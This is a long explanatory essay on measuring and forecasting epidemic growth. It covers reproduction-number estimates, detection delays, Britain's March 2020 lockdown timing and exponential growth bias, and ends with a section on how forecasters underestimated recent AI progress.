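For R = 2 the solution is about 0.20, so about one introduction in five dies out. For R = 1.1 it is 0.82. Clustering makes extinction much more likely. If nine people in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 20, R is still 2, but about 92% of introductions die out, and the chance that five in a row all die out is about 65%. A city could therefore see several imported cases die out by luck and wrongly conclude that the disease cannot spread there.

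Outbreaks that survive, by contrast, make R look higher than it is, because their early patients tend to infect more people than average. In the Poisson case, the first patient of a surviving outbreak infects R × (1 + q) people on average, which is 2.0 for R = 1.1. Epidemiologists usually study outbreaks that have grown large enough to notice, so their first estimates of R tend to be too high.

Imported cases cause another error when local spread is low, because they sustain the case count as a neutron source sustains the reaction in a subcritical pile. If ten infected travellers arrive every day and R is 0.8, the total settles at 50 infections a day, including the travellers. An analyst who takes all 50 for local infections will conclude that R is 1. The standard methods can allow for imports, but only if somebody has identified them.

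### Eight estimates for Germany

On 27 October 2020 the premier of Bavaria, Markus Söder, cited an R of 0.57 for the state, and opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health agency, reported 0.9 for Bavaria the same day. Söder's figure came from another research centre, whose model implied an average generation time of 10.3 days, while the institute assumed four. The longer generation time alone would lower 0.9 to about 0.76 under the simple formula, so the rest of the gap must come from other choices.

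*Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) compares the estimates that eight teams published for Germany. Two teams' estimates differed by 0.15 on average, which is a lot when R mostly stayed between 0.75 and 1.25. The teams often disagreed about whether R was above or below 1.

The researchers then reran the teams' methods with the same case data, generation time and, where a method used one, smoothing window, and aligned the dates. The gaps shrank to between 0.01 and 0.07, mostly because of the standardised window and generation time. The remaining disagreement came from the statistical methods themselves and was smaller than those two choices could produce. The aligned estimates could still be wrong, since they shared data and assumptions. The common generation time was a compromise, partly because one model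 could handle only a particular form of distribution.

Brockhaus and colleagues also compared each team's early estimates with those the same team made for the same dates 70 days later. For two of the teams, more than a third of the most recent estimates moved to the other side of 1, although about half of these reversals were tiny. One of these teams used a one-day window and did not correct for late reports. When it estimated the reproduction number for eight days earlier, the estimate later changed by 0.31 on average, and the 95% interval never contained the revised figure.

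Other teams' intervals nearly always contained the later figure, but they were so wide that they almost always included 1 as well. The centre that Söder had cited hardly revised its estimates, because they effectively averaged over 16 days. Stable estimates like these can still be out of date, or wrong in the same way every time.

### Current practice

Since June 2026, CDC has published weekly trends for COVID-19, influenza and RSV in local areas as well as states. Its model corrects for late reports, forecasts emergency visits two weeks ahead, and shifts the visits back by the average delay to approximate infections. Today's infections mostly show up in next week's visits, so the estimate of the current R depends partly on the forecast. The model also shares data between areas with many commuters between them, which improves estimates where cases are few but can hide real local differences.

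CDC reports the probability that R is above 1 instead of a single number. It calls infections "growing" if this probability is above 90%, "likely growing" from 75% to 90%, and "not changing" from 25% to 75%, with matching categories for decline. In February 2026, COVID-19 was "not changing" in 28 states, according to The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, February 24* (2026). Infections can get this label even when CDC's best estimate is that they are growing. If the estimate of R is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, the best estimate is 20% growth every generation, but the probability of growth is just under 75%, so the label is "not changing". CDC also warns in *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* that R does not measure how many people are infected, so R could be 0.9 with a handful of cases or a million.

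CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* reports that the categories gave an early indication of rising COVID-19 transmission in May 2024. CDC was evaluating its own tool over a single summer, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it raises false alarms.

Wastewater data do not depend on who gets tested. Infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewers, and Lison and colleagues estimate R from its concentration at treatment plants. They applied their model to between six and fourteen Swiss plants over three winters. Three samples a week gave nearly the same results as five. A variant that makes people shed more virus can still temporarily bias the estimate, much as expanded testing biases estimates based on case counts.

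Wastewater data do not remove the delay, because people shed virus over many days after infection. In three catchments in 2023/24, the model's same-week estimates of R for the COVID-19 virus differed from its later estimates by 0.06 to 0.09 on average. R peaked at only 1.14 to 1.19, so an error of that size is a large part of the distance from the threshold of 1. The 95% intervals contained the later estimate on at least 97% of dates, but the central estimates reliably showed changes only after two or three weeks.

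### How soon a crossing becomes visible

Better reporting can shorten these delays, but some delay would remain even if every infection were reported immediately. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with perfect reporting and known generation times. Estimates made in real time showed R rising above 1 about one generation time later than estimates made in hindsight. The lag was five to ten times shorter when R fell below 1.

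The difference comes mostly from the number of cases. R usually rises above 1 after a quiet period, when there are so few infections that chance can easily hide a change, and falls below 1 near the peak of a wave, when there are many.

Adding one generation time to CDC's average delays between infection and an emergency visit gives a rough minimum for detecting a rise in practice.

| Disease | Generation time | Infection to visit | Time to detect a rise | Growth by then if R = 1.2 | Growth by then if R = 1.5 |
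|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 2.9 days | 8.4 days | 11 days | 2.0-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Influenza | 3.5 days | 5.1 days | 9 days | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| RSV | 8.4 days | 9.9 days | 18 days | 1.5-fold | 2.4-fold |

Weekly publication can add up to seven days and smoothing a few more, so a realistic total delay for COVID-19 is two to three weeks. With perfect reporting, a fall in R for COVID-19 would be visible in less than a day, compared with about three days for a rise. Including the delay before an emergency visit raises these figures to about nine and eleven days, which removes most of the relative advantage in detecting a fall.

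Detection takes longer still if the rise begins in one place. A national R is an average of local ones, weighted by each area's share of infections. Suppose R is 1.5 in a region with 1% of the country's infections and 0.9 everywhere else. The national figure starts at 0.91 and takes about six generations to pass 1, by which time infections in the region have grown about elevenfold. Local estimates would show the rise sooner, but they are noisier because they rest on fewer cases.

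Parag and Donnelly conclude that governments may often have to act before they are sure, and that better and more varied data will help more than refining the statistics further. The COVID-19 figures support the case for better data, since about three quarters of the eleven days pass before the average patient reaches a hospital. Whether to act early depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If CDC's probabilities are accurate, officials who respond whenever infections are "likely growing" will be wrong between 10% and 25% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for ordering more tests but is harder to justify for closing schools.

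## Fast growth, late data and slow decisions in early 2020

In March 2020, Britain's epidemic was growing faster than the rate the government's scientific advisers had agreed on, and the government's figures were days old and missed most cases. The government announced a lockdown on 23 March, ten days after the health service told those advisers that hospitals would not cope. A public inquiry later concluded that the lockdown came a week too late.

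### What a delay costs

A quantity that doubles every D days goes through L/D doublings in L days, so it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

For a government, L is the total lag between the day its latest figures describe and the day a new measure starts to affect those figures.

| Total lag | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 4 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 8-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
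| 14 days | 25-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| 21 days | 128-fold | 38-fold | 8-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth over a given period, because the doubling time is in the exponent. Officials who think cases double every six days will expect eightfold growth over 18 days, but if cases really double every three days, they will grow 64-fold. Each extra day of delay, at any stage of the process, adds 26% to the number of cases when the doubling time is three days and 10% when it is seven.

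The formula also shows how early a government has to act to keep patient numbers below a limit. Suppose hospitals can take 10,000 patients and the lag is three weeks. The government has to act at 1,250 patients if the doubling time is seven days, but at 78, when most wards still have no patients with the disease, if it is three days.

This assumes that growth stays constant until the measure takes effect and then stops. The true growth is smaller if frightened people start staying at home before anyone tells them to, and larger if the measure only slows the epidemic.

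### Three days or six

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues found in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021) that confirmed cases in 18 European countries doubled about every three days on average before strong restrictions began. National figures ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days. The most cited early papers, which relied mainly on data from China, had estimated five to seven days.

Pellis and colleagues also measured how long an intervention took to affect case counts. People developed symptoms about five days after infection, and British patients reached hospital about five days after that. On 13 March the British government asked people with symptoms to isolate at home, but daily confirmed cases continued on their earlier trend for about nine more days and rose roughly eightfold. In Italy, cases also continued on their earlier trend for about nine days after schools closed on 5 March.

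Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who advised the government, thinks a doubling time of three days is somewhat too short for Britain, and his own estimate was about four. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he points out that countries were testing more people every week, which made case counts rise faster than infections. He preferred counts of newly diagnosed hospital patients, which gave doubling times of 3.7 days from one week's data and 4.2 days from two weeks' data.

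Expanded testing can't explain all of the growth, because Italian hospital and intensive care admissions also doubled every two to three days. Ferguson also accepts that measures taken in mid-March may have lengthened his 4.2-day doubling time. Most of this evidence is consistent with a doubling time of three to four days. At that rate an epidemic grows five- to eightfold in nine days, compared with about threefold at the five- to six-day doubling time British advisers were assuming.

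The long doubling times in the early papers may partly reflect a real difference in the virus. The virus that spread through Europe had a mutation that the original Wuhan virus lacked, and Ferguson thinks this was one reason it grew faster. But some researchers had found short doubling times in Chinese data as early as January. According to Pellis and colleagues, these results got less attention because some appeared only as preprints, while the longer estimates came from well-known groups and prominent journals. Pellis and colleagues sent their own findings to a journal at the end of March. After a month of review, the journal rejected the paper as not new enough, and when they resubmitted it, the journal rejected it as outdated.

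### Britain from January to 23 March

The government's main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on 22 January. The public inquiry's main report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), explains that SAGE advises but does not make policy. On 28 January Ferguson told another advisory committee that Chinese cases seemed to be doubling every three to four days, but warned that delays in confirming cases made this hard to judge.

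In February Britain mostly tested people who had recently travelled to high-risk areas or been in contact with a known case. SAGE's minutes for 11 February record eight confirmed cases, all infected abroad. Ferguson thought this uninformative, because the testing rules could hardly have produced any other result. On 21 February he urged Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, to assume that the virus was already spreading in Britain until surveillance showed otherwise.

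Systematic testing of some patients in intensive care and at family doctors' practices began on 25 February. By 4 March it had found several infected people with no link to travel. SAGE acknowledged on 5 March that the virus was spreading in the community but, according to its minutes, still saw no scientific reason to abandon containment. Ferguson says he disagreed with that conclusion.

On 6 March the modellers received their first detailed records, which covered 116 of the 164 known cases. Only three of these people were in hospital and had no link to travel. By 11 March there were 16 such patients.

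Ferguson and a colleague, John Edmunds, had a rough way to use deaths to estimate the infections that these records missed. If 1% of infected people die, each death implies about 100 infections. Death comes about two weeks after symptoms, and they assumed the epidemic grew tenfold in that time, so each death implies about 1,000 infections by the day it occurs. Partly from this method, SAGE estimated on 10 March that Britain had 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson now thinks this was far too low, because hospitals had probably missed many of the deaths too.

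At the same meeting he asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Later that day he wrote to one of them that the worst outcome would be to choose a milder policy, find its consequences unacceptable, and have to change course during a national crisis.

On 13 March he asked the health service's representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope with the numbers expected under that policy, and they said no. On 16 March SAGE advised much stronger measures, and the government asked people to reduce social contact and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. It announced school closures on 18 March, closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March and announced the lockdown on 23 March.

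By then better hospital data had shown how much the earlier records had missed. Even if numbers had doubled every three days, the 16 patients recorded on 11 March would have become only about 160 by 21 March, but hospitals reported 2,156. The earlier count was therefore too low by a factor of at least 13, which is nearly four doublings, or about two weeks of growth. An undercount like this has the same effect as a delay, because it makes an epidemic seem to be at an earlier stage than it is.

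Ferguson took part in these decisions, so he had a stake in how they looked, and he wrote his account three years later. But minutes and emails from the time support many of the steps he describes.

### Where the time went

The delays in this sequence had different causes. The table gives a conservative length for each delay and shows how much cases would grow in that time if they doubled every four days.

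| Lag | In Britain | Days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Delay before modellers received hospital records | 6 | 2.8-fold |
| Scientific judgement | Hospital warning on 13 March to SAGE's advice on 16 March | 3 | 1.7-fold |
| Decision | That advice to the lockdown on 23 March | 7 | 3.4-fold |
| Effect | New measure to a visible change in cases | 9 | 4.8-fold |
| Total | | 25 | 76-fold |

The real growth was smaller, because the measures of 16 March had already reduced contacts. But the judgement lag was arguably much longer than three days. On 3 March SAGE considered a paper in which patients far outnumbered beds in the reasonable worst case, even with the measures then under discussion. The health service did not confirm at SAGE that it could not cope until ten days later.

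Part of the delay was deliberate. Until 13 March, SAGE discussed timing on the assumption that the government wanted to lower the epidemic's peak without stopping it, a policy known as mitigation. Advisers feared that very strong measures would only postpone the epidemic to the winter, when hospitals are busiest. The best time to act under mitigation is about a month before the peak, whereas suppression, which aims to bring R below 1, limits infections more the earlier it starts. While mitigation was the aim, faster data alone would not have produced an earlier lockdown, although they might have led the government to abandon mitigation sooner.

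Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, gave a different emphasis when a parliamentary committee questioned him in 2020. He said the advice changed because cases were doubling in "three days instead of six or seven days", as quoted in the critical blog post *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023). He dated this discovery to mid-March and said SAGE then advised introducing the remaining measures as soon as possible.

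The post explains why such a revision matters. Suppose that test results arrive 12 days after infection and show 100 new infections a day. If cases double every five days, there are now about 530 new infections a day. If they double every three days, there are 1,600, a level the slower epidemic would take another eight days to reach. The faster epidemic also has a higher R, so the planned measures may no longer be enough. Cutting contacts to 40% of normal lowers an R of 2.4 to 0.96, so infections fall, but it lowers an R of 3.2 only to 1.28, so they keep growing.

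Other evidence suggests that the advisers revised their agreed doubling time later than Vallance remembered. Pellis and colleagues report that SAGE's consensus was still around five to six days when its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, met on 20 March. At that meeting, the subgroup saw two independent analyses that gave three days. Its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), issued that day, put the doubling time for intensive care cases at three to five days. Some members had used shorter figures earlier. A report Ferguson's team published on 16 March included a scenario with a doubling time of 3.8 days.

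Responsibility for the delay depends partly on when SAGE recognised the faster growth. If it knew by 16 March and said so urgently, ministers took a week to order a lockdown, but if it agreed on the faster growth only on 20 March, they took three days.

SPI-M-O also warned that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. At a doubling time of three to five days, admissions could grow between sevenfold and 128-fold before then. The subgroup said it could not usefully model further measures with so much uncertainty, but it expected London to run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures began that day.

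### The Inquiry's verdict and the disputed 23,000

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". The Inquiry found that it was clear by 13 March that the initial approach had failed, and that restrictions before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It concluded that a lockdown was unavoidable by 23 March and rejected the view that imposing one was wrong. It also found that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, acknowledged that decision-makers were under extreme pressure and often had no good option.

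The figure of 23,000 drew the most criticism. It came from a model by Ferguson's team, which estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths by 48%. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

On 19 February 2026 the UK's statistics regulator raised a similar concern about the Inquiry's executive summary, which had said that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. The Inquiry's secretary replied in an open letter, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report says "estimated" and "could have". He added that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusion about timing, which rested on all the evidence the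 Inquiry had heard.

The simple formula gives a larger effect than the model. With a doubling time of four days, locking down seven days earlier would have prevented about 70% of the deaths, compared with 48% in the model. A 48% reduction corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.4 days. The difference is plausible because, as Ferguson confirmed to the regulator, the model allowed for the voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown, which had already slowed the epidemic. The Inquiry gives the 48% for deaths up to 1 July, but Ferguson's statement gives it for deaths up to the end of November.

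Comparisons between countries provide a partial check. Hale's *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (2023) cites a study of the first wave which found that each day's delay in banning mass gatherings meant about 7% more deaths, and each day's delay in closing schools about 4% more. At those rates, acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths by about 38% and 26% respectively. These are effects of single measures, and governments that acted early may have differed in other ways, so the study cannot confirm the 48% figure, but it does support the claim that a week mattered a great deal.

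Neither result shows how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented in the long run, because people who avoided infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not claim that the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic would have been lower.

### An early lockdown and a false alarm

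A country can lose what it gains by acting early, as Bulgaria did. Its government locked down in spring 2020 at a much earlier stage of the epidemic than Britain did, and few people died before November. But by autumn it had lifted most restrictions, and it did not significantly reimpose them. Ferguson reports that deaths above the normal level in November and December amounted to about 0.25% of the population. That was a larger share than Britain lost in the first two years of the pandemic. New Zealand also locked down early, but it used the time to eliminate the virus and kept it almost entirely out for the rest of 2020.

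In 1976 the US government acted early against an epidemic that never came. In early February a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine influenza virus that experts thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught the swine virus, but investigators found no spread beyond the base.

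On 24 March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people before the government suspended it in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred cases in all.

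Officials had good reason to prepare, because manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine. If the government had waited for a second outbreak before ordering it, there would have been no time to use it. But the only known outbreak had stopped by March 1976, so the government had no doubling time to measure, and no known outbreak was growing while it waited. In March 2020, in contrast, British officials could see hospital admissions doubling every few days in Italy.

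Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration, argued that the government should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people. It could have stored the vaccine and waited for evidence of spread. David Sencer, who ran the national disease control agency and had proposed the programme, thought influenza would travel too fast for that. His worry was reasonable, because if cases doubled every week and vaccination took eight weeks, they could increase up to 256-fold before the campaign was complete. But by October nearly eight months had passed without a second outbreak, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. An epidemic was now much less likely than it had been in March, but the plan to vaccinate everyone had not changed.

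## Why people underestimate exponential growth, and when they are right to doubt it

In early 2020, British advisers overestimated the doubling time of the COVID-19 epidemic. Many people would have underestimated its growth even with the correct figure, because they guess too low when they extend an exponential curve in their heads. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. It weakens early warning, since a person can have accurate figures, see them rising, and still expect far too little growth over the next month.

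### Continuing a series of five numbers

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published the founding experiments on how people estimate exponential growth. They showed people an index of pollution that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so at the same rate it would reach 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct figure, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

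A simple formula described the answers well:

forecast = α × N₀ × e^(βgt)

Here N₀ is the latest figure, g is the true growth rate, t is the time ahead, and α is close to 1. β measures the bias and would be 1 for an accurate forecaster. Someone with a β of 0.2 forecasts as if the doubling time were five times as long as it is, and would expect the pollution index to reach only about 400. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that β was typically below 0.2 in these experiments and that a longer series did not help.

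Inverting the series, so that it fell instead of rising, did help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) describes an index that falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and should reach 3 five years later. People made much smaller errors with falling series, and about a quarter of those who worked from numbers got the right answer by the researchers' standard. Part of the improvement may come from the narrower range of sensible guesses, which runs only from 0 to 403. Fermi gained a similar advantage in Chicago by plotting a quantity that fell towards zero instead of a neutron count that climbed without limit.

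### Forecasts from real case counts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, tested 334 people in 43 countries. They showed participants three weekly case totals from a real but unnamed country, asked them to predict the next two, and paid extra for answers within 5% of the true figure. In the tasks that used later stages of an outbreak, the true totals averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth, while the median forecasts were 9,500 and 18,000.

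The forecasts curved upwards, but they were closer to a straight line than to the real curve. People with university degrees were, on average, more biased than people without them. Participants with larger errors reported staying at home less and avoiding gatherings less, but wearing masks more. These are only correlations, so they don't show that the errors caused the behaviour.

People who saw the totals as numbers made smaller errors than people who saw them on a graph. On an ordinary graph of exponential growth, the early points lie almost flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale turns the curve into a straight line, which is easier to extend. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports an experiment in which people overestimated growth on the logarithmic scale and misread individual values, while they underestimated growth on the ordinary scale.

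People underestimate exponential growth even when it has already happened. Lammers and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked participants in March 2020 to guess the number of known coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

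### Why doubling times and days help

Schonger and Sele, in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of the question makes a difference. On 25 and 26 March 2020, they gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a story about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases were growing by 26% a day and that protective measures would reduce this to 9%. Others read the same growth rates expressed as doubling times, three days without the measures and eight days with them.

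Half of the students estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days and how many the measures would prevent. The other half estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain. Nobody was supposed to use a calculator. The table shows the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of the measures.

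| Question | Correct answer | Students given growth rates | Students given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
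| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Doubling times help because they make the calculation easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings of three days each, and most people can double 1,000 ten times in their heads and arrive at about a million. With a daily growth rate of 26%, they would have to multiply by 1.26 thirty times. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day gives only about 8,600. The median answer from students given the growth rate was 15,000, which amounts to four doublings instead of ten. The median answer from students given the doubling time amounted to eight.

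People who only have a growth rate can estimate the doubling time from it. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. For growth of 26% a day, this gives 2.8 days, close to the true figure of 3.

Asking about time helps for a different reason. The time needed to reach a target is

t = D × log₂(target / starting number)

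so it grows in proportion to the number of doublings. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which is 30 days at the fast rate and 80 at the slow one, so the measures gain 50 days. A student who counts nine doublings instead of ten is wrong by half a million cases, but by only three days.

The question about avoided cases is harder because it requires two forecasts and a subtraction. Many students did worse on it than their own forecasts implied. Schonger and Sele found that, among students who answered it before making the two forecasts, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave a number smaller than the difference between their forecasts.

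The correct medians for the time questions slightly overstate how well the students did. Many students were still wrong, but their errors fell on both sides of the right answer and cancelled out. A month is also a natural guess for almost any question of this kind. Even so, an official explaining a costly measure would probably do better to say that it gives hospitals 50 more days than to quote a change in the growth rate.

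Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Schonger and Sele (2021) report in *Intuition and exponential growth* that 83% of the students given growth rates expected most other participants to guess too low on the fast-growth question, yet 90% of that group guessed too low themselves.

### Four attempts at correction

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) used a randomised experiment with 700 people in India to compare four ways of correcting the bias. Participants saw American case totals from March 2020 without knowing the country: 338 on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10. They then forecast the total for day 35, which was actually 556,676.

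| Help the group received | Mean forecast for day 35 |
|---|---|
| None | 33,325 |
| Forecasting in five-day steps | 118,844 |
| Steps, plus the true figure after each forecast, as a number | 495,668 |
| Steps, plus the true figure after each forecast, on a graph | 500,233 |
| Steps, plus a range from a statistical model | 480,460 |

Working in steps clearly helps, as it more than tripled the mean forecast without giving people any new information. Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that feedback and the model's range eliminated the bias, but much of that improvement was automatic, because people in the feedback groups had seen the true figure for day 30 by the time they forecast day 35. They were looking five days ahead instead of 25. Their average error for a single step was smaller than in the group without feedback, but their forecasts were still significantly too low.

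The group with the model's range could pick a number inside it. This is useful if the model is good, but Banerjee and Majumdar built theirs after the event. A forecaster working on day 10 would have had much more trouble.

### Three reasons for a low forecast

People may forecast less than exponential growth because they misjudge the curve, have reason to think growth will slow, or don't want to sound extreme. Better explanations and graphs can help people who misjudge the curve, but they should not change the mind of someone who expects a slowdown and may be right.

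The Swiss experiment isolates the mistake about the curve because its questions fix the growth rate at 26% a day, leaving no room to expect anything else. An expected slowdown also can't explain the guesses about the previous five days, because that growth had already happened. Poor memory could partly explain those guesses, but it does not explain on its own why they formed a straight line.

The mistake involves more than errors in multiplication. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but guessed too low for noisy exponential curves, even when they only had to point at the graph. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that people often offered to pay much more for a calculator than it was worth to them, and that they overestimated the accuracy of their own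 intuition.

The founding experiment is harder to interpret, because the five numbers its participants saw fit more than one curve. If the pollution index followed a curve that levels off at 10,000, its first five values would be 3, 7, 20, 54 and 146, almost the same as those the participants saw, but five years later it would be about 6,900 instead of 22,026. Schonger and Sele point out that most or all real processes of this kind eventually reach a limit. The psychologists Harvey and Reimers call the habit of expecting trends to flatten "trend damping", and it may be a sensible habit to have learned.

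Banerjee and Majumdar tried to rule out the possibility that people forecast too few cases because they expected the disease to slow down. They gave another group plain numbers from a formula, with no mention of a disease. This group's forecasts did not differ significantly from those of people who saw case counts and worked in steps, so the researchers attributed the errors to exponential growth bias. But the plain series, which began with 350, 1,005 and 2,883, grew more slowly than the case counts and was lower by the third number. If people gave similar answers after seeing faster growth in the disease data, some of them may have expected a slowdown. The experiment supports exponential growth bias but doesn't rule out that reasoned doubt also lowered some forecasts.

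The participants in these experiments had no reputation to protect, and some of the experiments paid them for accurate answers, so people make low forecasts even without social pressure. The experiments can't measure how much lower those forecasts become when a scientist has to defend a number in front of colleagues and is reluctant to stand apart from them.

### When the exponential forecast is wrong

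The American case counts also show how exponential extrapolation can fail. Between day 5 and day 10, cases doubled about every 2.7 days. Someone who understood exponential growth and assumed that rate would continue would have forecast 2.6 million cases for day 35, nearly five times the true number. Another 25 days at the same rate would have brought the total to 1.5 billion, more than four times the population of the United States.

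Growth therefore had to slow at some point, but the size of the population does not explain why it slowed so soon. From 4,661 cases, infecting everyone would have taken about 16 more doublings, or roughly 44 days at the early rate. Growth more likely slowed because people and governments reacted to the epidemic, as they did in Europe. Changes in testing may have contributed too.

After day 10 the actual doubling time averaged 3.6 days, while the mean forecast from people who received no help implied 8.8 days. The straightforward extrapolation was about two doublings too high, and the unaided forecast was about four too low. Those who expected growth to slow were right, but it slowed far less than they expected.

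A doubter can avoid both errors by naming what will slow the growth and estimating how many doublings away it is. A shortage of people left to infect was too far off to slow growth much within 25 days. A change in behaviour was a good reason to forecast fewer than 2.6 million, but it would have had to be very large and almost immediate to keep the total near 33,000.

### Forecasts of AI progress

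Professional forecasters know how to calculate exponential growth, but most of them have recently underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

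Todd, a writer on AI, also scored his own forecasts, and some of the main figures are below. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
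| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

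One of the two reasons Todd gives for his own low numbers closely resembles the laboratory bias. He had been adding instead of multiplying, because he had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%.

His other reason is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a capability doubles every 12 months on the old trend and every six on the new one, after 18 months it will have grown 2.8-fold or eightfold. A forecaster who takes the midpoint in doublings will predict about 4.8-fold growth. If the faster trend continues, this will be 40% too low, even though the forecaster made no mistake about exponential growth.

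This also makes the agreement among so many low forecasts weaker evidence of a bias. They covered the same industry over the same months, so nearly all of them could be too low simply because the faster trend unexpectedly persisted. If progress had returned to the old trend, many of the same forecasts would have been too high. And if AI research speeds itself up enough for growth to become faster than exponential, even a forecast that correctly extends the exponential trend will be too low.

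Company leaders presumably have the same intuitions as everyone else, yet they erred in the other direction. They see unreleased models, which should improve their forecasts, but they also have products to sell, which may inflate those forecasts. Social pressure could have lowered other people's forecasts. Todd recalls that many readers accused him of repeating company hype in his 2025 article, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called a correct forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". Neither example shows that anyone lowered a forecast to avoid such criticism.

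Some well-known AI forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI progressing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. At that speed, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

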